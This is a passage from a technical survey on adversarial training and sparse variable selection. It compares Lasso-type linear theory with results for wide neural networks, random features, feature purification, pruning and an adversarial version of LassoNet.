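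Such a network is nearly linear, as a short calculation shows. Take $a_k = \pm1$ and an activation with φ(0) = 0 and slope one at zero. Setting $\theta_k = a_k b/\sqrt h$ is enough to represent a linear function $x^\top b$. Each node then receives $\pm x^\top b/\sqrt h$, which is one per cent of the prediction in size when h = 10,000. A smooth activation is almost linear at such small values, and the total error is at most of order $1/\sqrt h$.

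The ReLU has a kink at zero, so it needs a different argument. With weights of this form, nodes with positive $a_k$ are active when $x^\top b$ is positive, and nodes with negative $a_k$ are active when it is negative. The ReLU theorems assume that the squares of the positive and the negative output weights have equal sums, which makes the network's output linear in $x^\top b$.

When p is small compared with $\sqrt n$, the adversarial risk of the trained network converges to the lowest adversarial risk of any linear model. For smooth activations and a bounded outcome variance, the width h must be large compared with $(p\log n)^2$. With p = 10 and n = 1,000, $(p\log n)^2$ is about 4,800. A network with that many nodes has 48,000 trained weights, 48 times the number of samples, but the extra weights do not prevent convergence.

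Like the linear model, the network interpolates under ℓ2 attacks when p/n diverges and does no better than predicting zero. For smooth activations, the theorem requires a width well above $np(\log n)^4$, which is 1.6 million nodes for 20 samples and 1,000 inputs. The ReLU version has no width condition. In this regime, the outcome depends on the number of inputs per sample and hardly at all on the number of weights.

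Because the networks behave like linear models, they should also have the same dense ℓ2 target. If the inputs are correlated and the network reaches the linear optimum, it must depend on x₃ as the linear target does, for both values of c. The theorems do not show whether a network far from its starting point could achieve a lower risk.

The remedy for the linear failure was a Lasso penalty, for which Xing and colleagues prove consistency when the inputs are uncorrelated. They give no network version of that theorem, only experiments. The linear approximation suggests what one might look like. Let $b = \frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_k a_k\theta_k$ be the effective coefficients, again with $a_k = \pm1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

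$$|b_j| \le \|W_j\|_2 ,$$

with equality when input j spreads its weight evenly over the nodes with the right signs. The smallest group penalty that gives the effective coefficients b is therefore $\lambda\|b\|_1$, exactly the Lasso penalty, whatever the width.

Unlike the group penalty, a penalty on the absolute value of each separate weight equals $\lambda\sqrt h\,\|b\|_1$ however the weight is divided among the nodes. It therefore does not discourage concentrating all the weight in one node, which takes the network out of the nearly linear regime. The group penalty looks like the better candidate for a proof, but the proof would still need an argument that training stays in that regime when p is much larger than n and the penalty has kinks.

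### What an attack penalises in a nonlinear network

For a linear model, the attack turns into an exact penalty on the coefficients. For a smooth network and a small radius, the corresponding worst-case error is approximately

$$|y - f(x)| + \delta\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_* ,$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ contains the derivatives with respect to the inputs, and the norm is again the dual of the attack norm. The penalty now varies from sample to sample and acts on the function, not on the weights.

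The difference between the two attacks remains after this change. Suppose f does not use x₃, and add ε times a function that does, where ε is small. The derivative with respect to x₃ was zero everywhere and is now of order ε. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this adds a penalty proportional to |ε|, which has the same kink at ε = 0 that keeps Lasso coefficients at zero. Under ℓ2 attacks, the x₃ derivative adds only a term of order ε² wherever the other derivatives are not all zero.

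So ℓ∞ adversarial training could in principle exclude inputs from a network, but this first-order calculation does not prove that it does. The added function also changes the fit and the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂, and the resulting gains can outweigh the added penalty, as they do for the Lasso at c = 0.55. Even if the best function does not depend on x₃, the network's weights on x₃ may be nonzero and cancel out.

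Under ℓ2 attacks, the training dynamics give no extra sparsity in the linear case. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once, with the number of samples proportional to p. It covers single-index models, which apply one function to a linear combination of the inputs, but not networks. For squared error, the adversarial risk evolves like that of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and ridge penalty that change over time. The ratio of $\|\beta\|_2$ to the residual standard deviation governs these dynamics and also determined κ in the population formula. If the process converges, its limit is a ridge solution, the same dense kind of model that exact minimisation gives.

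### Random features: more parameters under attack

In the lazy theorems, width has no separate effect once the network is wide enough. To vary the number of parameters on its own, Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analyse the random features model

$$f(x) = \sum_{l=1}^N\theta_l\,\varphi(u_l^\top x).$$

The directions $u_l$ are random and stay fixed, so adversarial training chooses only the N output weights $\theta_l$. The true model is again linear, with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and $\|\beta^*\|_2 = 1$, and the attack is ℓ2. As N, n and p grow in proportion, the paper derives an exact limit for the adversarial risk, which agrees closely with simulations at p = 100 and n = 300.

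Without an attack, the error peaks when the number of features N equals the number of samples n, and is lowest as N/n tends to infinity. Under an attack of radius up to 0.5, with no noise and n = 3p, where p is the input dimension, the best N is larger than n but finite, and adding features beyond it raises the risk. When n/p is much larger, even a radius of 0.1 can make the risk rise with N over the whole range.

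For radii of one or more, the trained model does worse than predicting zero at every N. Hassani and Javanmard call this somewhat surprising, but the linear formulas make it less so. With noise variance 0.5, predicting zero becomes the best linear strategy at δ ≈ 1.02, so at δ = 1 the best linear model is barely better than predicting zero. Without noise, the best linear model at δ = 1 improves on predicting zero by only ten per cent, and a moderate estimation error is enough to cancel that improvement.

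Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, for a broad class of input distributions, a smooth fit to noisy training data requires many parameters, because the sensitivity of the fitted function to its inputs must be at least of order $\sqrt{np/N}$. This result is compatible with the previous one, despite seeming to point the opposite way, because it applies only to models that fit the training data nearly perfectly. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a smaller model can be less sensitive if it gives up the exact fit.

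Random features give no information about variable selection, because each direction $u_l$ puts weight on all p inputs, so the function depends on every input unless the output weights happen to cancel. Results for random features show harm only to prediction under attack.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

The ordinary adversarial risk also counts perturbations that change the correct outcome, as moving x₁ far enough may do. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026; first released in 2025) exclude such attacks in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. Their labels depend on the score $x^\top\beta^*$, so a consistent attack $\Delta$ must leave the score unchanged, which means $\Delta^\top\beta^* = 0$.

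A linear classifier that predicts the sign of $x^\top\hat\beta$ is vulnerable to a consistent ℓ2 attack at x if

$$\delta\,\|\hat\beta_\perp\|_2 \ge |x^\top\hat\beta| ,$$

where $\hat\beta_\perp$ is the part of $\hat\beta$ perpendicular to β\*. A rescaled copy of β\* has no such part, so no consistent attack can fool it. This gives variable selection a direct role in robustness. At c = 0.45 and δ = 0.5, the ℓ2 target was (0.55, 0.55, 0.25). Used as a classifier, it is open to a consistent ℓ2 attack of that radius on about 10 per cent of inputs, and to some attack on 33 per cent. All of the 10 per cent comes from the weight on x₃. The ℓ∞ target, (0.42, 0.42, 0), has no consistent attacks at any radius.

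Vilucchio and colleagues study over-parameterisation by giving the classifier p features that are transformations of d hidden variables, and taking p, d and n to infinity at fixed ratios. They find that more features can lower the overall error under consistent attacks while making certain inputs more vulnerable, and that these trends can reverse when p becomes extremely large.

Both can happen because the overall error under consistent attacks is the clean error plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attack can flip. If extra features reduce the clean error from 20 to 12 per cent and raise the flipped share from 5 to 8 per cent, the total falls from 25 to 20 per cent, even though attacks now succeed on more inputs.

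The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Hassani and Javanmard measure squared error, which depends on the size of the coefficients, and shrinking them towards zero is a defence. In classification, rescaling the coefficients does not change the predictions, so only their direction matters. The random-features study also allows every perturbation in the ball, including those that change the true outcome. Neither result supports a general claim that over-parameterisation helps or harms robustness.

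### Feature purification

The models so far are linear or have fixed hidden features. In 2020, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li analysed a two-layer ReLU network that learns its features. Each input in their model is a combination of perpendicular hidden features, only a few of which are active at a time. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features' values.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives each hidden node a strong weight on the features it should detect, plus tiny weights on very many others, which they call dense mixtures. These hardly affect predictions on clean inputs but make the network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training removes them, a process they call feature purification. The purified network withstands every perturbation within a certain radius, even though it was trained only against a simple gradient-based attack.

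A toy example shows why thresholds matter. Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which 11 are active on each input with random values ±1, and the label is the sign of their sum. The adversarial perturbation has Euclidean length 0.1.

| Model | Inputs that the attack can flip |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier that adds up all features | 99.9% |
| One node per feature, which ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5 | None |
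| The same nodes, each with an extra weight of 0.01 on every feature | 45% |

All three models classify every clean input correctly. Against the linear classifier, the adversary moves each feature by 0.001, and these shifts add up to 10. In the second model, the inactive nodes do not respond to such shifts. In the third, the small extra weights let the shifts in all 10,000 features reach the 11 active nodes.

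Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general form of the result in the first row. At the perturbation radius they consider, no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial can be robust, however it is trained. The same holds for the neural tangent kernel, the standard approximation to a lazily trained network. The nearly linear regime of Xing and colleagues is therefore too limited to show purification.

Among results for neural networks, this is the closest to variable selection under attack, because it proves that adversarial training removes unwanted weights. But it removes them from individual nodes, not from the model as a whole. Every hidden feature in this setting affects the label, so there is no irrelevant variable to exclude. A feature is usually a combination of many inputs, so a purified node can still have a nonzero weight on every input. The theorem also shows that the unwanted weights become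 small, not exactly zero.

Another limitation is that the radius shrinks as the dimension grows, and Xing and colleagues object that this avoids the difficulties of training at a fixed radius. Extending the result to variable selection would require hidden features that coincide with the inputs, including some irrelevant ones that are correlated with the relevant ones.

### Which linear results carry over

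| Linear result | Status for neural networks |
|---|---|
| An adaptive penalty selects S without the irrepresentable condition, for fixed p and no attack | Extends to fixed analytic networks (Dinh and Ho), if each step finds the global minimum |
| Adversarial training reaches the robust optimum when p is small | Extends to wide, lazily trained two-layer networks on linear data |
| ℓ2 adversarial training interpolates and fails when p/n diverges | Extends to the same networks and data |
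| A zero coefficient shows that a variable is irrelevant | Fails, because weights can be nonzero without affecting the function |
| The attack equals an exact penalty on the coefficients | Fails in general, but holds approximately for smooth networks at small radii |
| At some radii, no linear classifier can be robust | Fails, because a purified network can be |
| Adaptive adversarial training selects S for fixed p | Unproved, though the sketch above suggests that it extends |
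| A Lasso penalty makes ℓ2 adversarial training consistent when p is much larger than n | Unproved in the paper that gives the linear theorem |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training excludes irrelevant variables under an irrepresentable condition | Unproved, with only the first-order calculation in its favour |
| The Lasso recovers S from slightly corrupted training inputs | Unproved, since none of the network theorems above covers corrupted training data |

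## Simulations and real-data tests with linear models

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses β\* and can therefore count the irrelevant variables an estimator selects and the relevant ones it misses. This is not possible with real data, because the true support is unknown. Most experiments on adversarial perturbation report prediction error or training loss instead of these counts, even when the support is known.

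| Experiment | n | p | s | Inputs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, interpolation | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | Gaussian | Training and test loss |
| Maurya and Honorio, simulation | up to about 4,600 log p | 128 to 512 | 20 | Independent Gaussian | Exact recovery of S |
| Maurya and Honorio, blog posts | 52,397 | 276 | Unknown | Real | Agreement with the Lasso on clean data |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, diabetes | 442 | 10 | Unknown | Real | Coefficient paths |
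| Ribeiro and colleagues, wheat | 504 plant lines in all | 1,000 and more | Unknown | Real, correlated | Test error |
| Xie and Huo, fixed p | Varies | 10 | 3 | Independent | Coefficient paths |
| Xie, precision matrix | 40 | 30 | 57 edges | Each variable linked to its neighbours | Edges found, accuracy |

None of the regression simulations in the table is known to include an irrelevant variable that correlates with the relevant ones, so they cannot test whether the irrepresentable condition matters under attack. The simulations that do test the condition, such as Zhao and Yu's comparison of signs at c = 2/3, have no adversary.

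### Simulations of interpolation

In the interpolation run with ℓ2 attacks described earlier, the training loss vanished but the test loss did not. Xing and colleagues repeated the run 100 times. They do not state its input covariance, though their low-dimensional linear simulations use uncorrelated inputs.

The smoothed attack weakens as the residuals shrink, so a model that fits the data exactly is not attacked during training. This alone could have produced the first result, so Xing and colleagues repeated the run without smoothing. They found the same pattern, as expected from the formulas. For uncorrelated inputs, the interpolator's squared length is about 0.22, so at δ = 0.1 its training loss under the full attack is only about 0.002, compared with an outcome variance of 11. The pattern also held with p = 5,000.

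The experiment has a known support but does not measure variable selection, and it would have been a poor test of it. With uncorrelated inputs, Fano's inequality (a standard information bound) implies that any method has at most a 46 per cent chance of finding the ten relevant variables, averaged over the possible supports, even if it knows that each relevant coefficient equals one. Wainwright's threshold for the Lasso would be about 149 samples, whereas the experiment uses 20.

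Two low-dimensional simulations use p = 10, all coefficients equal to one and σ = 1. In the first, with n = 1,000 and δ = 3, the loss fluctuated from step to step unless the attack was smoothed. The best robust model predicts zero when δ exceeds about 1.2, so gradient descent was moving toward zero coefficients, where the loss is not differentiable. In the second, the adversarial test loss came close to its theoretical minimum. At δ = 0.5, the clean loss stayed above the noise variance of 1, and the population formula gives a clean loss of about 1.35.

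### Recovery curves with corrupted training inputs

Maurya and Honorio measured selection by running the Lasso on corrupted data 200 times for each combination of n and p and counting how often it selected exactly S. They drew 20 relevant coefficients with absolute values between 0.1 and 1, added outcome noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and corrupted every input with independent Gaussian noise.

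Recovery became certain, in the sense that all runs succeeded, at n = 275 log p on clean inputs, 1,150 log p with input noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 4,600 log p with 0.2. For p = 512, this gives:

| Input noise | Samples needed | Multiple of s log p | Multiple of s² log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,720 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 7,170 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 28,700 | 230 | 11.5 |

The curves for the three values of p overlap once n is divided by log p. This supports the logarithmic dependence on p, but it is consistent with both s log p and s² log p, because s is 20 throughout. Doubling s would separate them, since s log p would double and s² log p would quadruple. Wherever recovery is certain, n exceeds p, so ordinary least squares would also have a unique solution in those problems.

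The fourfold increase from noise of 0.1 to 0.2 occurs because noise in the inputs acts like extra noise in the outcome, with variance proportional to $\|\beta^*\|_2^2$, which is about 7.4 here. The total noise variance is 0.077 at noise of 0.1 and 0.30 at 0.2, a ratio of 3.9. Going from clean inputs to noise of 0.1 raises the variance about 31-fold but the sample size only about fourfold, probably because the clean runs have so little noise that chance correlations between variables limit them instead.

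The curves must come from a smaller penalty than the one Maurya and Honorio report, which sets λ to twice the lower bound in their theorem. With input noise of 0.1, the part of that bound that does not shrink with n already makes λ about 0.31. For independent inputs, the Lasso drops every variable whose coefficient is smaller than λ, and only about one draw in 200 has all 20 coefficients above 0.31. With noise of 0.2, λ would be about 1.2 and the Lasso would select nothing. The penalty actually used may have been of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, which the paper recommends for practical use. The sample sizes in the table depend on whatever constant that penalty had, so they do not test the theorem's constants.

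The design is also easy for the Lasso. With independent inputs and independent noise, an irrelevant variable is uncorrelated with the part of the signal that the recorded relevant variables miss. In the three-variable example with c = 0.45, such a correlation brought x₃ into the model at small penalties, however large the sample. Here both of Sørensen and colleagues' conditions for the naive Lasso hold in the population.

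An adversary could do much more damage than random noise with a similar amount of perturbation. Suppose the adversary adds a small multiple a of each relevant variable, signed to match its coefficient, to one irrelevant variable. With 20 relevant variables, the irrepresentable condition fails once a exceeds 0.05, or slightly more if the learner standardises the variables. The perturbation then has a standard deviation of about 0.23. It prevents the Lasso from selecting the correct variables even with unlimited data, whereas random noise of 0.2 on all 512 variables raises the sample size the Lasso needs.

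### Perturbations that depend on the inputs

Maurya and Honorio also tried two perturbations that they describe as more complicated. In the first, half the samples receive random signs in every coordinate and half receive Gaussian noise. In the second, half receive a randomly signed multiple of their own clean input and the rest receive Gaussian noise. The Lasso recovered the support in both cases.

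These perturbations are much weaker than the earlier ones. Each has a Euclidean length of 0.1, or between 0.004 and 0.009 per variable for these values of p, compared with 0.1 per variable for the Gaussian noise in the main experiment. The random sign in the second perturbation makes its covariance with the inputs zero, although the paper calls it correlated. This perturbation multiplies a whole sample by a number between 0.99 and 1.01, so the relation between relevant and irrelevant variables barely changes.

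Success against these perturbations is thus consistent with the theorem but gives little evidence of how the Lasso would perform against an adversary who tries to mislead it. The theorem allows the perturbations to depend on the inputs, and a systematic dependence with the same sign in every sample would have been a harder test.

### Agreement on real data

Maurya and Honorio tested the Lasso on real data consisting of 52,397 samples from blog posts, with 276 variables for predicting the number of comments. They ran the Lasso on the original data, treated the selected variables as the true support, then perturbed the inputs and ran it again. They scored the overlap with F1, which is twice the number of variables selected both times divided by the sum of the two selection sizes.

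The F1 scores were 0.946 for Gaussian noise, 0.939 for the mixture of signs and Gaussian noise, and 0.949 for the perturbation built from the inputs. When the perturbation was not scaled to each variable's standard deviation, F1 was 1. If both selections have the same size, a score of 0.946 means about one in 19 selected variables changed.

This is useful evidence that the Lasso's selection is stable under these perturbations at this sample size, but not that the selection is correct. At c = 0.55 in the three-variable example, the Lasso selects x₃ on clean data, and mild noise does not remove it. The F1 score would be 1 even though both selections wrongly include x₃. F1 also treats an extra variable and a missing one the same way, so it does not show whether the noise added or removed variables.

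### ℓ∞ adversarial training compared with the Lasso

Ribeiro and colleagues compare adversarial training with the Lasso on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. Plotted against $\|\hat\beta\|_1$, the coefficient paths of the two methods are almost indistinguishable. Like the Lasso, adversarial training sets coefficients to exactly zero, and at similar points along the path. It can therefore be used for variable selection, but it will also tend to make the same selection errors as the Lasso.

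The methods differ more when p exceeds n. With n = 60, p = 200 and independent Gaussian inputs, the training error of the Lasso and ridge regression falls gradually as the penalty shrinks. With adversarial training, it drops abruptly to zero at the radius $\bar\delta$ given by the theorem. Ribeiro and colleagues found this drop in all five kinds of data they tried, including random nonlinear features of the diabetes data and variables that are noisy measurements of one hidden quantity.

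They do not measure how the jump affects variable selection. With noisy outcomes, the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator generally needs as many nonzero coefficients as there are samples, here 60. If only ten variables were relevant, at least 50 of the selected ones would be false inclusions at every radius below $\bar\delta$.

They also report that the training radius with the lowest test error under attack does not always equal the attack radius. This is unsurprising when data are scarce, because the training radius also acts as a penalty against fitting noise, and the best value for that purpose depends on n and p as well as on the attacker.

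### Genotype data

The wheat data come closest to the problem that motivates sparse regression. They contain the genomes of 504 plant lines, and Ribeiro and colleagues use a subset of about 1.1 million positions to predict a trait. At p = 1,000, the Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training, each with its best penalty or radius, predict clearly better than the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator. As p increases, the three methods come to perform similarly, and the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator predicts better than the minimum-ℓ2-norm one.

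They also tested whether one can choose the radius without knowing the noise level. The theorem's radius depends on the true noise w, so they replaced it with a random Gaussian vector ξ and set

$$\delta \propto \frac{\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty}{\|\xi\|_1}.$$

Adversarial training with this radius predicted about as well as a Lasso whose penalty was chosen by five-fold cross-validation over the full range. The comparison also included the square-root Lasso, with its penalty chosen similarly. Predicting about as well as the cross-validated Lasso is probably the best practical argument for ℓ∞ adversarial training in these experiments, because it replaces a search over many penalties with one calculation.

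The argument applies only to prediction. Neighbouring positions on a genome tend to be correlated, and that is when the Lasso has trouble identifying the right variable and test error is least informative about whether it has. If two positions have a correlation of 0.99 and only one affects the trait, using the other loses just 2 per cent of the variance that the right one would explain. The similar errors at large p illustrate the same point, since an interpolator uses roughly as many positions as there are training plants, while a tuned Lasso can use far fewer.

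### Coefficient paths and the adaptive version

For Xie and Huo's design with ten independent variables, the limiting formulas predict how often ordinary and adaptive adversarial training should exclude all seven irrelevant ones. The following probabilities are calculations for σ = 1, not results from the paper:

| Method | Radius | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $n^{-2/3}$ | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
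| Ordinary | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| Adaptive | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.97 | above 0.999 |

This design could therefore settle whether $n^{-1/2}$ is the only rate that recovers sparsity, as Xie and Huo claim. Coefficient paths give only a rough idea of such probabilities, so the test requires simulating many data sets and counting exact zeros. The adaptive version would do well in this design, but so would ordinary training with a larger radius. The adaptive version's advantage could be seen only with correlated variables, as at c = 0.55.

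Xie and Huo's theorem on group perturbations concerns prediction error, so selection has to be compared separately. For an irrelevant group of ten independent variables, the limiting probability of excluding all ten is 0.4 per cent if an ordinary ℓ∞ adversary can move each variable by $1/\sqrt n$. It rises to about 22 per cent with a group adversary whose Euclidean limit is $\sqrt{10/n}$, the length of the largest ℓ∞ attack on the group. The group penalty does better because it keeps or excludes the group as a whole, but a radius of this order is still too small for reliable selection.

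### Precision matrices

Xie's test of adversarial precision-matrix estimation does count edges. Of the 435 possible pairs, 57 are true edges. The percentages given earlier mean that the method finds between six and seven of these on average, along with about two false ones. Most of the edges it finds are therefore real, but it misses about 50.

The gain over an equal penalty on standardised data is about one edge. The variables differ in scale, which can break the classical incoherence condition, so this design comes closer than the regression simulations to testing a selection condition. But the sample is too small. Each variable has up to five nonzero entries in its row, so $d^2\log p$ is about 85, more than twice the number of samples even before multiplying by any constant. With so few edges found, one cannot tell whether edges were missed because the condition fails or because there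 is too little data.

### Counting selections under injected noise

In the *2D Stability Selection* method of Nouraie and colleagues (May 2026), the learner adds the noise and keeps the variables that the Lasso selects in most half-samples at every noise level. The half-samples and the noise deal with different errors. An irrelevant variable that matches the outcome noise by chance in one half-sample will often fail to match it in another. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann, who introduced the half-sample method in 2010, bounded the expected number of false inclusions. If the Lasso selects 20 of 1,000 variables on average and the final model keeps those selected in more than 90 per cent of half-samples, the bound is 0.5. The bound assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. This assumption fails for a variable like x₃ that correlates with the relevant ones.

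The noise can help exclude such variables. In the earlier example with one strong and two weak relevant variables, the Lasso selected an irrelevant variable on clean inputs but dropped it at v = 0.1. That variable's count would fall as the noise increased, while the relevant variables would remain selected, so with an infinite sample the method would select the correct variables even though the Lasso does not.

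At c = 0.55 the noise does not help, because the Lasso selects x₃ at every noise level and x₃ gets a full count. At c = 0.45 and λ = 0.1, the Lasso omits x₃ at first and selects it once v exceeds 0.0125. A rule that requires selection at all levels correctly leaves x₃ out, but only because the learner starts with clean inputs. If the inputs already contain independent noise of variance 0.25, which the learner cannot remove, the Lasso selects x₃ from the first noise level onward, and the count for x₃ looks like that of a relevant variable.

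## Experiments with neural networks

Some experiments on sparsity in adversarially trained networks add a penalty on the absolute values of all the weights and measure accuracy. Others make the network select a subset of its inputs, which is much closer to variable selection. The support is unknown in every experiment below that includes an adversary.

### A penalty on every weight

A Lasso penalty made ℓ2 adversarial training consistent in sparse linear models, and Xing and colleagues tried the same penalty on neural networks. They first trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU nodes to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST. They used a small random sample of images to imitate the case where p exceeds n. The adversary could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, enough to turn nine pixels from black to white.

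After 2,000 passes through the data, the network classified every training image correctly even under attack, with or without the penalty. Over 30 repetitions, accuracy on test images under attack was clearly higher with the penalty.

Part of this gain may have come from pixels that are black in every training image. The weights on these pixels start at random values, and clean images provide no gradient to change them. Once the network withstands the attack on its training images, the adversarial loss also provides little gradient, but the penalty keeps shrinking these weights. Counting the nonzero weights of each pixel would test this explanation, but Xing and colleagues report only accuracy.

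Their second experiment used all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a much deeper network called WideResNet34-10. These are the percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Attack | Test images | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | Clean | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | Attacked | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | Clean | 82.9 | 84.8 |
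| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | Attacked | 50.3 | 54.3 |

The gains under attack are 1.3 and 3.9 percentage points, with reported standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.4, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the theory for sparse linear models does not explain them. Each image has 3,072 input values, far fewer than the number of samples, although the network's roughly 46 million weights greatly outnumber both.

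A simpler explanation for the CIFAR-10 gains could be less overfitting, with sparsity playing no part. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that a network's test accuracy under attack often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls. They tried several remedies, including penalties on the absolute values of the weights, and none clearly beat stopping early.

These scores are now well below the best. Researchers usually compare models on the RobustBench leaderboard, which measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. For the ℓ∞ attack in the table, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model in first place. Other entries that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from the leaderboard in March 2026 score between 63 and 66 per cent. For ℓ2 attacks, Zekai Wang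 and colleagues had reached about 85 per cent by 2023. Progress on the leaderboard appears to have slowed, since *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10, none newer than 2024.

The older scores probably come from a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the real gap is likely larger. Most of the progress came from bigger networks and millions of artificially generated training images. The 2021 experiment cannot show whether a weight penalty would still improve such a model.

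### Why sparse weights do not select inputs

The first layer of WideResNet34-10 consists of 16 filters that slide across the image. Each filter has 27 weights, nine for each colour, so 432 weights connect the network to all 3,072 inputs. If a penalty set all of these weights to zero except the central red weight of one filter, the network could still use the red value of every pixel. In such a network, zeros in the first layer can therefore remove a whole colour but not an individual pixel.

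The MNIST network connects each pixel to the hidden nodes separately, so it could drop individual pixels. But to drop one, it must set all of that pixel's first-layer weights to zero, which a penalty on separate weights does not encourage. The first layer has about 800,000 weights. If 99 per cent of them were zero and the zeros were scattered at random, each pixel would keep about ten connections, and the chance that any pixel lost all its connections would be about 3 per cent.

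Pruning removes weights to make networks smaller. The pruning methods tested in *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) typically start from an adversarially trained network and give each weight an importance score. They keep the weights with the highest scores, adjust the scores to lower the adversarial loss, and then retrain the remaining weights on adversarially perturbed inputs. *S2AP* adds a step before each score update that shifts the scores in the direction that most increases the loss. This makes the choice of weights less sensitive to small differences between scores.

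Adversarially trained networks tolerate heavy pruning. When an existing method called HARP prunes a smaller WideResNet, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is 50.1 per cent with 80 per cent of the weights removed, 50.6 per cent with 95 per cent removed, and 44.7 per cent with 99 per cent removed. The extra step improves accuracy under attack in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 20 of 24 on a dataset of house-number images. The CIFAR-10 gains are at most 1.3 points, and many are smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

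Piras and colleagues also report that the choice of weights becomes more stable, by which they mean that it changes less during a single training run. Comparing the chosen weights across runs would be difficult because hidden nodes are interchangeable. Reproducibility is a meaningful question for variable selection because inputs, unlike hidden nodes, are not interchangeable.

Evidence on whether pruning helps or harms robustness is mixed. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which networks with up to 96 per cent of their weights removed were more accurate under attack than the originals. But *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) finds that concentrating a network's weight in a few nodes or directions makes it more vulnerable, and that adversarial training does not remove the effect.

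Their bound on a layer's sensitivity to ℓ∞ attacks suggests how both can be true. For a fixed sum of squared weights, and if nothing else changes, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{number of inputs per node}}}{\text{number of dominant nodes}} .$$

The bound falls when the network uses fewer inputs and rises when it relies on fewer nodes. In a layer with 784 inputs, keeping only 50 would lower the bound by a factor of about four if the sum of squared weights stayed fixed. In the linear theory, too, an ℓ∞ attack can do more damage when the same sum of squares is spread over more coefficients. In practice the sum rarely stays fixed, because the remaining weights can grow during retraining.

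### How LassoNet selects inputs

LassoNet is a network designed to select inputs. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output, called a skip connection, so the prediction is $x^\top\beta + g(x)$, where g is an ordinary network. Training minimises

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\|\beta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |W_{jk}| \le M|\beta_j| ,$$

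where $W_{jk}$ is the weight between input j and hidden node k in the first layer. If $\beta_j$ is zero, all the first-layer weights of input j must be zero too, so the function does not depend on it. Setting M = 0 switches the network off and leaves the Lasso. The default is M = 10.

The model can still select an input that matters only through interactions, but the input must have a nonzero skip weight. For y = x₁x₂ with independent inputs, the best linear coefficients are zero. With M = 10, a first-layer weight of 1 requires a skip weight of at least 0.1, which adds at least 0.1λ to the penalty. The network can then cancel the linear effect of that skip weight.

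Training begins with all inputs and no penalty. The algorithm then raises λ in small steps, starting each time from the previous solution. After every gradient step, it solves a small optimization problem for each input. This shrinks $\beta_j$ and enforces the limit on $W_{jk}$, and it can set both to exactly zero.

Without a limit on the later weights, the objective alone does not force the network to drop any input. A ReLU network computes the same function if we divide its first-layer weights and biases by a positive constant and multiply its next-layer weights by the same constant. The skip weights can then shrink as well, because g can supply the linear part of the prediction. If M is positive and the network is wide enough, the penalty can therefore become arbitrarily small with almost no change in the predictions. The selection must then depend on how training proceeds, and Lemhadri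 and colleagues find that starting from all inputs gives better models than starting from none. Dinh and Ho's selection theorem for networks avoids this problem by assuming bounded weights.

One experiment comes close to testing variable selection with a known support. Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 variables of a data set on Boston house prices. The model with the lowest test error used 13 inputs, 12 of them real variables. Choosing 13 inputs at random would include at least 12 real variables about once in 60,000 tries. But the noise columns were independent of the real variables, so none of them resembled x₃ in the three-variable example. Also, nobody knows whether all 13 real variables matter for house prices.

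### Adding an adversary to LassoNet

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, train LassoNet on perturbed inputs so that it will select features that are less sensitive to small changes. For a loss ℓ(x), the ℓ2 perturbation of length δ that increases the loss most is, to first order,

$$\Delta = \delta\,\frac{\nabla\ell(x)}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2} .$$

At each value of λ, training repeats the following steps for every small batch of samples:

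1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, and perturb each input by Δ.
2. Form the mixed loss $(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x) + \alpha\,\ell(x+\Delta)$, with α chosen on validation data.
3. Take a gradient step on the weights, treating Δ as fixed.
4. Apply LassoNet's shrinkage step.

To first order, the mixed loss equals $\ell(x) + \alpha\delta\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2$, so the method adds a penalty on the length of the gradient. As in the linear case, an ℓ2 attack creates no exact zeros by itself, so they all come from LassoNet's penalty.

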